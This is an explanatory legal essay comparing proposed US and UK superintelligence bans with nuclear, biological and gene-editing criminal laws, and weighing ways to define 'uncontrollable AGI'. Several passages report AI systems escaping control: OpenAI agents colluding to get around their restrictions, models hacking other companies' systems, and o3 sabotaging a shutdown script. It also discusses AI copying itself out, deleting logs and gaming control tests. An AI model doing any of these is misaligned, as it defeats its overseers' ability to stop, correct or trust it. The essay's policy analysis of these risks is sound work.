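In English criminal law, a reckless person is normally aware of the risk, but ControlAI's definition is broader. The prosecutor must show a substantial risk that the activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. The prosecutor must also show that the defendant went ahead despite the risk or failed to give it due consideration, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. Someone who never thought about the risk could therefore be convicted, although under the *Model Penal Code* that person would be negligent, not reckless.

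Two further rules would help the prosecution. The court would presume a substantial risk if the defendant's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. Breaking the rules on precautions in a way connected with that risk would be enough to establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company that skipped the required filtering and ended up with a model much better at hacking could therefore face the main charge as well as the fine.

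The court must also consider any extra precautions the defendant took to prevent a superintelligence from coming into existence. Precautions for managing one afterwards do not count, so a developer could not defend against the charge by pointing to an excellent containment system, which is close to what Magata would require developers to build.

### Penalties and the global ban

The draft allows life sentences for individuals and turnover-based fines for companies. A company that continues the prohibited activity could also face a daily fine of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. Judges would have to consider how much control an offender had and whether the offender was a senior decision-maker.

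After a conviction, the court must order the forfeiture and, normally, the destruction of the model's weights, training data, code and hardware. The penalties do not include dissolving the company, but for a company whose main asset is a model, forfeiture might be worse than the fine.

ControlAI also included lesser offences to protect the inspection system. Hiding information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an emergency order to stop work could each be punished by up to two years in prison. These offences would be far easier to prove than the main ones, because the court would not have to decide whether anything was a superintelligence.

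The draft does not apply to activities wholly outside the United Kingdom. Since the largest AI companies do much of their work elsewhere, the government would also have to seek an international agreement for a worldwide prohibition. The agreement should include inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Ministers would have to hold or jointly hold an international meeting on the subject at least every six months and report to Parliament annually. The draft sets no penalty for ministers if they fail to secure an agreement.

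The American bill has a similar aim. It would require the new department to work with the State Department towards agreements banning superintelligence, and the summary also lists export controls as a way to stop other countries from building it.

### Prospects in Congress and Parliament

Cappelletti thinks the American bill is unlikely to pass, because Republicans control Congress and lawmakers have struggled to agree on even much milder rules. President Trump told the United Nations in the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Some people who worry about superintelligence also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. If Congress does not pass the bill before its present term ends in early January 2027, the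 bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Casar already seems to be planning for that. In an interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, explains that this term often refers to AI research that needs no human intervention. People still set the priorities and judge the results, so a bill that used this definition would prohibit something that does not yet exist.

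But when the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, according to Reason. If Casar simply reused the trait about automating or greatly speeding up research, the new bill would be much shorter than the old one but might affect the leading companies just as much.

The British bill has more visible support. On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*). They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Sobel counts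 over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's broader call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill will probably fail as a result, since bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government help. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November, and there is no sign that it has advanced since. MLex notes that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue, and Sobel's has drawn a fair amount.

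### Should there be a ban at all?

Supporters argue that AI companies have shown they cannot control even their current systems. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Such incidents are good evidence that companies' safeguards are inadequate, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because better safeguards might have prevented them.

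Sobel went further, telling Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. If that is right, no precautions would be enough, and licensing would only give official approval to a disaster. This is the best argument for a ban over regulation, but it would no longer hold if researchers learned how to keep such systems under control. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the American bill in a personal capacity, expects a ban to be a good thing "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's prohibition is permanent.

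The sponsors also distrust voluntary promises. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each said that they would stop or pause development if they could not make their systems safe, and Sanders's office accuses them of doing nothing meaningful to keep that promise. Casar argues that no other industry gets to decide how much risk the public should bear. These objections support making the promises enforceable, but a ban on superintelligence would go further, because it would apply even to a company that had found a safe method.

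Some of the people who could go to prison under the American bill support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He accepts that superintelligence could go "extremely right" but thinks people "shouldn't be playing such games". Someone who gives great weight to the benefits, such as faster medical progress, could see the same uncertainty as a reason to continue more carefully.

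Opponents most often bring up China. Trump described AI as a race and told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". On this view, an American ban would hand victory to a rival without making anyone safer. Sanders replies that even Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That comparison supports a treaty better than a unilateral ban, because Reagan did not give up American missiles before negotiating, whereas the bill would impose a ban and a pause at home while the government looked for an agreement.

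ControlAI presents a national ban as a first step towards an international one. A country that has restrained its own companies may be more persuasive in negotiations, but it would also have less to offer in return for other countries' restraint. Trump's argument works only if someone can control a superintelligence, because otherwise the country that builds one first gains nothing from it.

Schlangen objects that the American bill would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Criminal law already bans some dangerous objects on that basis, and supporters of the bill would say that after a permanent loss of control it would be too late to punish anyone. The objection is stronger against the ban on precursor traits than against the ban on superintelligence itself, because a system that "could lead to" a danger is one step further from the harm.

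### The two bills compared

The American column combines the introduced bill with the sponsors' summary of 3 September. The information on attempts and on the penalty for companies comes from the summary. The British column follows ControlAI's draft.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited system | Beats humans in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state's authorities |
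| Precursors | Six traits; a system with any one is illegal | Four skills, plus automated AI research |
| Prohibited acts | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | Developing superintelligence or facilitating its development; deploying or operating it; pursuing automated AI research |
| Mental element | Intent or recklessness | Intent or recklessness for development; intent for deployment, operation and automated research |
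| Attempts | Covered, along with circumvention | No special clause; the general law of attempt applies |
| Maximum for individuals | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| The system itself | New department supervises the destruction of any superintelligence | Court orders forfeiture and normally destruction |
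| Other countries | Government must pursue agreements on a ban | Government must seek a worldwide ban |
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced; lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Introduced; government opposed |

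## How are comparable dangers, such as nuclear and biological weapons, criminalised?

When Sanders and Casar set a maximum of 20 years in prison, they compared it with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Legislators have also created crimes covering biological weapons, the release of genetically modified organisms and the birth of gene-edited babies. In all four fields, a small group of people could start something that nobody can undo. Some of these laws ban an object outright, while others punish a single step or the lack of a permit.

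### Atomic weapons in American law

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to knowingly participate in developing an atomic weapon, or to make, acquire, possess or use one. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the weapon worked or endangered anyone. The ban also applies to Americans abroad, whereas ControlAI's draft does not.

Congress first banned private atomic weapons in 1946, 22 years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This supports Mamak's view that a country can create a crime without waiting for an international agreement. But in 1946 only the American government had the bomb, and it exempted its own programme, as it still does. A country that banned superintelligence for everyone, including its own government, would give up much more.

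American law treats civilian nuclear power differently from nuclear weapons. It defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon or to help develop one. A power station uses the same physics for another purpose, so Congress requires a licence instead of banning it. A person who wilfully runs a reactor without a licence faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage. AI does not fit clearly into either category, because the same model might design medicines and also be able to escape from its developer.

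Employees of firms that build or supply nuclear plants can commit a crime even when nothing goes wrong. They are guilty if they knowingly and wilfully break a safety rule and the violation could have significantly impaired a basic component had nobody detected it. A similar rule for AI would cover an engineer who deliberately disabled a required safeguard, even if a colleague noticed before the system got out, a case that Mamak's draft does not cover.

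Prosecutors sometimes convict people of offences other than the main one. In 2010, they charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos National Laboratory physicist, with conspiring to take part in developing an atomic weapon for Venezuela, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Workers at Los Alamos Charged with Transmitting Classified Nuclear Weapons Data* (2010). He had given classified data to someone he believed was a Venezuelan official. The department's *U.S. Sentencing Memorandum as to P.L. Mascheroni, January 12, 2015* (2015) lists guilty pleas to communicating weapons data, keeping government records and lying to the FBI, but none to developing a weapon. He was sentenced to five years in prison. In an AI case, prosecutors might likewise rely on lesser offences, such as hiding information from an inspector.

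### Does 20 years match the nuclear penalties?

Under US law, the minimum sentence for developing an atomic weapon has been 25 years since 2004. It rises to 30 years if the offender uses the weapon or threatens to, and to life if somebody dies. The highest sentence in the AI bill is lower than the lowest sentence for this crime, which its sponsors seem to have in mind. The bill's highest sentence doesn't match the pre-2004 law either, which set a maximum of ten years in ordinary cases but allowed life for offenders who meant to injure the United States or help a foreign country.

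The comparison fits two related crimes in Title 18 of the U.S. Code better. A person who wilfully takes part in a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, or knowingly gives the programme material support, faces up to 20 years in prison. So do most people who deal unlawfully in nuclear material, for example by taking it across a border. Sanders and Casar wrote of penalties "related to" developing nuclear weapons, a phrase loose enough to include these crimes, though most readers would take it to mean building a bomb.

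A lower maximum is arguably justified because the AI bill also punishes recklessness. Someone who recklessly trains a model with a precursor trait is less to blame than someone who knowingly builds a bomb. But if the sponsors are right about the danger, that does not explain why someone who deliberately creates a superintelligence should face a shorter sentence than the bomb-maker. The British draft, with its life sentences, is closer to the American law on atomic weapons.

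In March 2026, a New York judge sentenced Takeshi Ebisawa to 20 years in prison for crimes that included trying to sell nuclear material from Burma to a man posing as an Iranian general (DEA, *Foreign National Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, 2026). The sentence also covered drug trafficking, weapons and money laundering offences, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for the nuclear crimes alone.

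American law makes it a crime to possess nuclear material without authority in circumstances likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage. It is enough that somebody has told the defendant such circumstances exist, which makes the law suitable for undercover operations. Congress removed the requirement that the defendant know about the dangerous circumstances in 1996. If legislators followed this example for AI, a prosecutor might need to prove only that a developer released a system deliberately, not that the developer knew it was uncontrollable.

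### German nuclear crimes

Section 307 of the German Criminal Code deals with causing a nuclear explosion that endangers people or valuable property. It separates the offender's attitude to the explosion from their attitude to the danger:

| The explosion | The danger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Intentional | At least 5 years in prison |
| Intentional | Negligent | 1 to 10 years |
| Negligent | Negligent | Up to 3 years or a fine |

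The first grade applies to anyone who "undertakes" to cause an explosion, so an attempt carries the same penalty as success. If an intentional explosion kills somebody and the offender was at least reckless about the death, the sentence is ten years to life in the first grade and at least five years in the second.

The middle grade would suit a company that intentionally publishes a model's weights but negligently assumes that people can still control the model. Mamak's draft has no middle grade, so a court would have to treat the whole offence as either intentional or unintentional. The Swiss Criminal Code (1937) is simpler. It has one offence of wilfully causing serious danger with nuclear energy or radiation and another of doing so negligently, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Neither country convicts people who took proper care.

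For an AI system that escapes from a laboratory, a better German model may be Section 311, on releasing radiation in breach of regulatory duties. The radiation only has to be capable of causing harm, so the prosecutor need not prove that anyone was in danger. An operator who negligently releases radiation that could do damage beyond the plant's grounds faces up to two years in prison. Legislators could write a similar offence for data centres, but a regulator would first have to set the duties. Radiation can be measured with a meter, but a court would need other evidence to establish what an escaped AI system could do.

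Germany also imposes one to ten years in prison on anyone who obtains nuclear fuel or the necessary equipment in preparation for a particular explosion. In Austria, the crime need not be definite yet, but the offender must have the purpose of making it possible, according to JUSLINE's *§ 175 StGB Vorbereitung eines Verbrechens durch Kernenergie, ionisierende Strahlen oder Sprengmittel*. Neither rule would cover a developer who intends no harm, which is the weakness Magata found in preparatory offences.

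A permit requirement lets prosecutors convict someone without proving a harmful purpose. Under the German provision in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, handling nuclear fuel without the required permit carries up to five years in prison, whatever the person wanted it for. A legislature could apply the same rule to large stocks of AI chips. But far more businesses own chips than own nuclear fuel, so it would have to set a threshold that exempted most of them.

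Under German law, a court may reduce the sentence for an intentional explosion if the offender voluntarily gives up the plan or averts the danger. Someone who caused the danger through negligence alone escapes punishment if they voluntarily avert it before substantial damage occurs. Someone who abandons their preparations also escapes punishment. A similar rule would be useful in an AI offence, because a developer who has just lost control of a system may be the only person who knows, and the threat of a long sentence gives them a reason to keep quiet. Mamak's draft offers no reward for raising the alarm. But the German rule would need some adjustment, because a developer might report an escape immediately and still fail to stop it.

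### Biological weapons

Section 175 of Title 18 of the US Code contains the two main American offences for biological weapons. One is knowingly developing, producing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, including for attempts, threats and conspiracies.

Congress added the second offence in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks. The offence is knowingly possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that no protective, research or other peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the defendant planned to hurt anyone.

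An exception for peaceful purposes would leave ordinary AI research alone, but it would also protect the people the law is meant to restrain, since developers of AGI nearly always have a peaceful purpose. This may be why ControlAI's draft rules out such a defence.

Congress dropped the purpose test for smallpox. Since 2004, it has been a crime to knowingly make or possess the virus without authority from the health secretary, and the minimum sentence is 25 years, the same as for an atomic weapon. This offence is probably the closest biological equivalent to a ban on superintelligence. Its definition is also unusually precise, covering viruses that can cause human smallpox and derivatives that contain more than 85 per cent of the smallpox virus's gene sequence.

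Prosecutors have used the weapons offence mainly against people who wanted to hurt somebody. James Everett Dutschke received 25 years in prison in 2014 for posting letters laced with the poison ricin to President Obama, a senator and a judge. Scientists with legitimate work are harder cases. Thomas Butler, a plague researcher in Texas, reported in 2003 that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. He received two years in prison, but most of his convictions concerned research money and the rest concerned sending plague samples to Tanzania. Many scientists thought the prosecution would discourage others from reporting problems. A badly drafted AI offence could discourage safety researchers in the same way.

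Neither offence in Section 175 covers an accidental leak from a laboratory. Prosecutors can instead turn to workplace safety law, as they did in Britain after Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox in 1978. Parker worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham. The prosecution argued that the virus had travelled from the laboratory through a duct, but the university's lawyers disputed this and the court acquitted the university. The prosecution knew what had killed Parker and where the nearest source was, but still struggled to prove how the virus had got out. Proving how an AI got out might be even harder if it could delete its own logs.

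### Releasing genetically modified organisms

The existing offence closest to Mamak's proposal is in Section 39 of Germany's Genetic Engineering Act. Releasing genetically modified organisms without a permit, or running a laboratory for higher-risk genetic work without one, carries up to three years in prison or a fine. The maximum rises to five years if the offender intentionally endangers somebody's life or health, valuable property or an ecologically important part of nature. Attempts are crimes too, and a negligent release can lead to a year in prison.

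For the basic offence, the prosecutor does not have to show that the organism was dangerous, so a researcher who plants a modified potato without permission is guilty even if the potato is harmless. A parliament could do the same for AI by requiring a permit before anyone deployed an advanced system or published its weights. The court would then only have to decide whether the developer had a permit, and the regulator would decide in advance whether people could control the system. But a developer could go to prison for releasing a safe system without a permit, which may be why the German penalties are so much lower than those in the AI bills.

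The Act defines release as *deliberately* putting organisms into the environment, so a modified mouse that escapes from its cage would not normally count. An AI law limited to deployment would have the same gap, because it would not cover a system that escapes.

Some German farmers sowed rapeseed without knowing that it contained genetically modified seed, and officials ordered them to destroy the crop. The Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2012 that this was still a release, because the farmers had sown the seed deliberately. The case was about the order to destroy the crop, and a criminal conviction would also have required proof of at least negligence. An AI statute could similarly treat a company that deliberately published a model as having released it, whether or not the company knew what the model could do.

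### He Jiankui and gene-edited babies

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Such changes are called germline edits, because the children can pass them on to their own descendants. Another woman in the experiment later gave birth to a third gene-edited child.

Chinese rules already prohibited such experiments but did not make them a specific crime. Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen found that none of them was qualified to practise as a doctor and that they had forged ethical approval documents. It sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000 at the time. The colleagues received shorter sentences, one of them suspended.

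This solution depended on luck, because a qualified doctor who had done the same thing might have had a good defence, although the children would have been no safer. Slabe found a similar gap in the law after OpenAI's agents escaped.

China's legislature closed the gap with an amendment that took effect in March 2021. The amendment makes it a crime, if the circumstances are serious, to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The usual maximum sentence is three years in prison, but particularly serious cases carry three to seven. Because the provision does not mention negligence, the prosecutor must prove intent.

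The Chinese offence begins at implantation, so it does not punish a scientist merely for editing an embryo in a laboratory. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 applies earlier, punishing the artificial alteration of human germline cells with up to five years in prison, but it exempts some work on cells that will not be used for reproduction. An AI law would face the same choice between punishing people when they create a dangerous system and waiting until they release it. Waiting is riskier for AI, because a system might escape while its developers are still testing it, whereas an edited embryo cannot implant itself.

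### How far do the comparisons go?

The main offences differ considerably in how much they require the prosecutor to prove:

| Offence | Prohibited act | Mental element | Earlier conduct | Maximum | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic weapons | Taking part in development, possession, use and similar acts | Knowledge | Attempt and conspiracy | Life | Mascheroni: charged, but convicted of other crimes |
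| German nuclear explosion | Causing an explosion that endangers people or property | Intent or negligence, graded separately | Obtaining fuel or equipment for a particular explosion | Life if somebody dies | No nuclear explosion has occurred in Germany |
| US biological weapons | Developing or possessing an agent as a weapon, or without a peaceful justification | Knowledge | Attempt and conspiracy for the weapons offence | Life; 10 years for unjustified possession | Dutschke: 25 years |
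| German genetic release | Releasing modified organisms without a permit | Intent or negligence | Attempt | 5 years if the release endangers others | Rapeseed farmers: order to destroy crops, no punishment |
| Chinese embryo offence | Implanting an edited or cloned embryo | Intent | General rules on attempt and preparation | 7 years | Created after He Jiankui's conviction |

Irreversibility is the best reason to compare these dangers with uncontrollable AGI. The biological examples come closest because viruses and modified plants, unlike nuclear bombs, can multiply without human help, as an escaped AI might. All these laws also allow a court to convict somebody before a catastrophe, so an AI offence that did the same would not be new.

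Enforcement is also easier when few people can cause the danger, because investigators can concentrate on a small number of suspects. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare material and expensive equipment, and training the most advanced AI takes more computing power than most organisations can afford. This advantage disappears once a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then copy them at almost no cost, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium.

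The comparison is weakest on physical evidence. American law defines enriched uranium by the proportions of its isotopes, which a laboratory can measure. After the authorities seized Ebisawa's samples, a nuclear forensic laboratory found uranium, thorium and weapons-grade plutonium in them. Similarly, Finnish officials used a genetic test in 2017 to confirm that orange petunias, which European garden centres had been selling for years, were genetically modified without approval. No comparable test can show a court that a set of weights will resist human control. Experts can test a model's abilities, but the result may depend on how they run the test and which tools they give the model.

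No private citizen has a good reason to own an atomic bomb or a vial of smallpox, so Congress can impose very long sentences without deterring much useful work. Advanced AI, by contrast, has many lawful uses, and the same developers would provide both the useful systems and the dangerous ones. The laws on genetic engineering are a better guide, because they leave most of the technology legal and punish particular steps or the lack of a permit. But a permit system depends on the regulator judging the risks correctly. German officials can require researchers to study a modified plant in a greenhouse and then in a small field before releasing it more widely. An AI system that seemed controllable in a laboratory might behave differently once it had access to the internet, and by then the regulator might be unable to withdraw it.

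## Can a statute define "uncontrollable AGI" clearly enough?

A laboratory can test whether seized material is plutonium, but "uncontrollable" and "AGI" both describe what a system would do in situations that may not have arisen yet. Legislators therefore need words or numbers to stand in for these two terms. If they choose badly, juries may be unable to convict anyone, or judges may strike the law down.

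### Fair warning

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. American courts enforce it through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which they derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. A criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that police and prosecutors can enforce it arbitrarily.

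The leading modern case is *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon. Federal law raised the minimum sentence to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, a category that included any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors argued that Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted. The Supreme Court struck the clause down because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate its danger and decide whether it was dangerous enough, all without guidance. But the Court saw no general problem with laws that apply a substantial-risk standard to what a defendant actually did.

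A ban on releasing a system that "poses a substantial risk of escaping human control" might survive a vagueness challenge, because the jury would judge an actual system and its release. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is closer to the clause in *Johnson*, since the jury would have to imagine a future system and guess how likely it was to come about.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids convicting people of something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights also takes it to mean that people must be able to foresee what will make them guilty, with a lawyer's help if necessary. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager who had sold products such as vitamin C that French law reserved for pharmacists argued that the definition of a medicinal product was too imprecise. The court accepted that the definition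 had grey areas but found no violation, partly because people who run a business can take advice and should be especially careful about legal risks. An AI company with a legal department would therefore have a weak claim that a statute was too vague, though a student who downloads a model's weights might have a stronger one.

Some campaigners would define the banned system by its outcome, as anything that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that such a law would come too late, the same objection Magata makes to result offences. That is true of a law that requires extinction to have happened. A court could apply a "could lead to" test earlier, but only by predicting what the system might cause.

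Legislators could define uncontrollable AGI in at least five ways: by human-level capability, precursor traits, training compute, failure in a control test or lack of a licence. OpenAI's Astra is a good test case because it is a leading model and banning it could affect millions of people.

### Human-level capability

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, uses human performance as part of its definition of superintelligence. A superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them: it can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it can "potentially" modify itself in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control".

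Defence lawyers could argue at length about what "easy", "potentially" and "plausibly" mean. In S. 2938 this vagueness does little harm, because the bill doesn't punish anyone for building a superintelligence. The Department of Energy would only study whether AI systems were getting close to one.

The bill also leaves open which humans the system has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and divides intelligence into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory. Each area contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI Score", and a system is AGI only at 100 per cent. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent.

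A percentage score for general intelligence depends on how the scores for separate abilities are combined, so it is a less clear statutory test than it looks. Suppose a system scores 100 per cent in nine areas and zero in the tenth. Its ordinary average is 90 per cent, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares the results of averaging methods that penalise weaknesses to different degrees. If Parliament wrote one method into the statute, it would be deciding a question that scientists still dispute.

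*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult definition also does not specify whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it. Experts can also reach opposite conclusions about the same model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues saw a form of general intelligence in GPT-4, the model that scored 27 per cent.

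If releasing AGI were a crime, the prosecutor in a case about Astra would begin with Greg Brockman's remark, reported by Axios, that it might qualify as AGI. The defence would reply that one weak area is enough to keep a system below 100 per cent. The verdict would then depend on which expert the jury believed, and OpenAI could hardly have known that in advance.

Even a perfect definition of AGI might cover the wrong systems. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept ignores how an AI system's abilities and strategies change when it deals with other agents. It proposes measuring a system's capacity to influence settings with other agents, and any incentives it has to harm them. This may describe danger better, but it would be even harder to prove in court.

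### Precursor traits

A list of traits has the advantage that a jury can examine what a system can do today. The lawyer's essay on outcome definitions favours this approach and argues that nuclear treaties succeeded because they banned concrete precursors.

The six traits in the Sanders and Casar bill are less concrete than a stock of enriched uranium. One is the ability to deceive humans, which a program that can bluff at poker has. Another is giving "uplift" to weapon design, which could mean anything from explaining school chemistry to producing a working blueprint. If judges treat the six as examples rather than a complete list, "any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence" might also include a better memory or a faster chip.

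Schlangen argues in Reason that the list describes models already in use, citing the press release in which the bill's sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are listed traits. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Schlangen concedes that people could argue about whether a doubling amounts to "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that simply "automate" it.

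The companies' own figures support Schlangen. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Astra would very probably be illegal under this definition.

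The best reply is that the sponsors mean to cover today's models, since they argue that companies have already lost control of some of them. A law is not vague just because it bans something people already own. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, many thousands of people owned them legally, and they were given time to hand them in for compensation. Congress could likewise give companies time to remove a banned trait from their models, as the September summary by Sanders and Casar seemed to allow.

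If Congress adds a transition period, this resolves the complaint about fairness but not the one about scope. A law that makes the leading models of 2026 illegal is a ban on present-day AI, whatever its title, and its supporters would need to defend it as a ban.

### Training compute

Computing power is much easier to prove. For many language models, engineers estimate the number of training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations:

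6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

The threshold in S. 2938 is ten times the one in the Sanders and Casar bill. A prosecutor could check the developer's figures against its chip records and electricity bills.

But the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained for hacking might do more damage than a large one trained to translate novels, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A company could also stop training just below the threshold. S. 2938 does not specify whether to count the operations another model uses to generate training data, and these operations could be a large part of the total.

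The Secretary of Energy could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This gives developers plenty of warning but makes the response slow when the technology changes.

OpenAI does not normally publish its training figures. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Astra is almost certainly above the lower threshold and probably above the higher one. If exceeding a threshold were the crime, OpenAI would be guilty because of the size of a training run, even if the model was harmless.

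S. 2938 avoids this by using the threshold to decide whose systems the government should test. Developers above it would have to join an evaluation programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer who refused, or who deployed a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day but no prison term. Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop the bill.

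### Failing a control test

A control test comes closest to what people mean by "uncontrollable". A statute could make it a crime to release a system that, when tested, fails to stop on command, accept corrections or stay inside a sealed network.

The definition would need careful wording. S. 2938 defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one that meets any one of seven criteria, which include subverting a shutdown mechanism but also behaving contrary to an operator's instructions. If a shoe shop tells its chatbot to discuss only shoes and the chatbot helps a customer with algebra, that counts as a loss-of-control scenario. Such a broad definition is reasonable in S. 2938, which uses the term to collect data about incidents, but in a criminal statute it would make nearly every AI company guilty.

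A narrower test might be whether the developer can switch the system off. Astra would probably pass, because OpenAI can disconnect or stop renting the computers that run it. But the test would miss a model that obeyed in the data centre and then copied itself elsewhere.

Small details of a test can also change its result. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down. It did so much more often when the researchers left out an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. A statute would have to specify the instructions, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the pass mark. Developers would then know what to train for, and a model might learn to pass the test without becoming easier to control.

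### Operating without a licence

A licensing law, like the German rules on releasing modified organisms, makes the crime depend on whether the release was licensed rather than on what the system can do. If the law required a licence for Astra, granting one could make its release legal without any change to the model's weights.

Legislators would still have to define who needs a licence, and computing power is the obvious criterion. A regulator, unlike a jury, can ask for more tests, approve a limited release or reconsider its decision a year later.

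The five definitions give quite different answers about the same model:

| Definition | What the prosecutor must prove | Would releasing Astra be a crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level capability | The system matches people across most domains | Uncertain; experts would disagree |
| Precursor traits | The system has a listed ability | Very probably |
| Training compute | Training took more than a set number of operations | Almost certainly at 10²⁵, probably at 10²⁶ |
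| Control test | The system failed a specified test | Yes on the wording of S. 2938; probably not if OpenAI need only be able to switch it off |
| Licence | The developer had no licence | Only if OpenAI had no licence |

### Proving that nobody can control a system

If uncontrollability is part of the crime, the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is easiest after a system has escaped. Logs might show that the operators spent a week sending it commands that had no effect. Even then, the defence could claim that the operators would have regained control with one more day's work.

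Before an escape, the question is what the system would do, and a well-known argument in computer science seems to suggest that nobody can answer it. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues set it out in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Suppose a checking program could tell, for every possible program, whether it would harm humans. Someone could then take any ordinary program and add a harmful action that happens only when the program finishes. The combined program would be harmful if, and only if, the original one finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program would ever finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist. The paper concludes that such a method cannot guarantee containment, and that no general procedure can identify every superintelligence.

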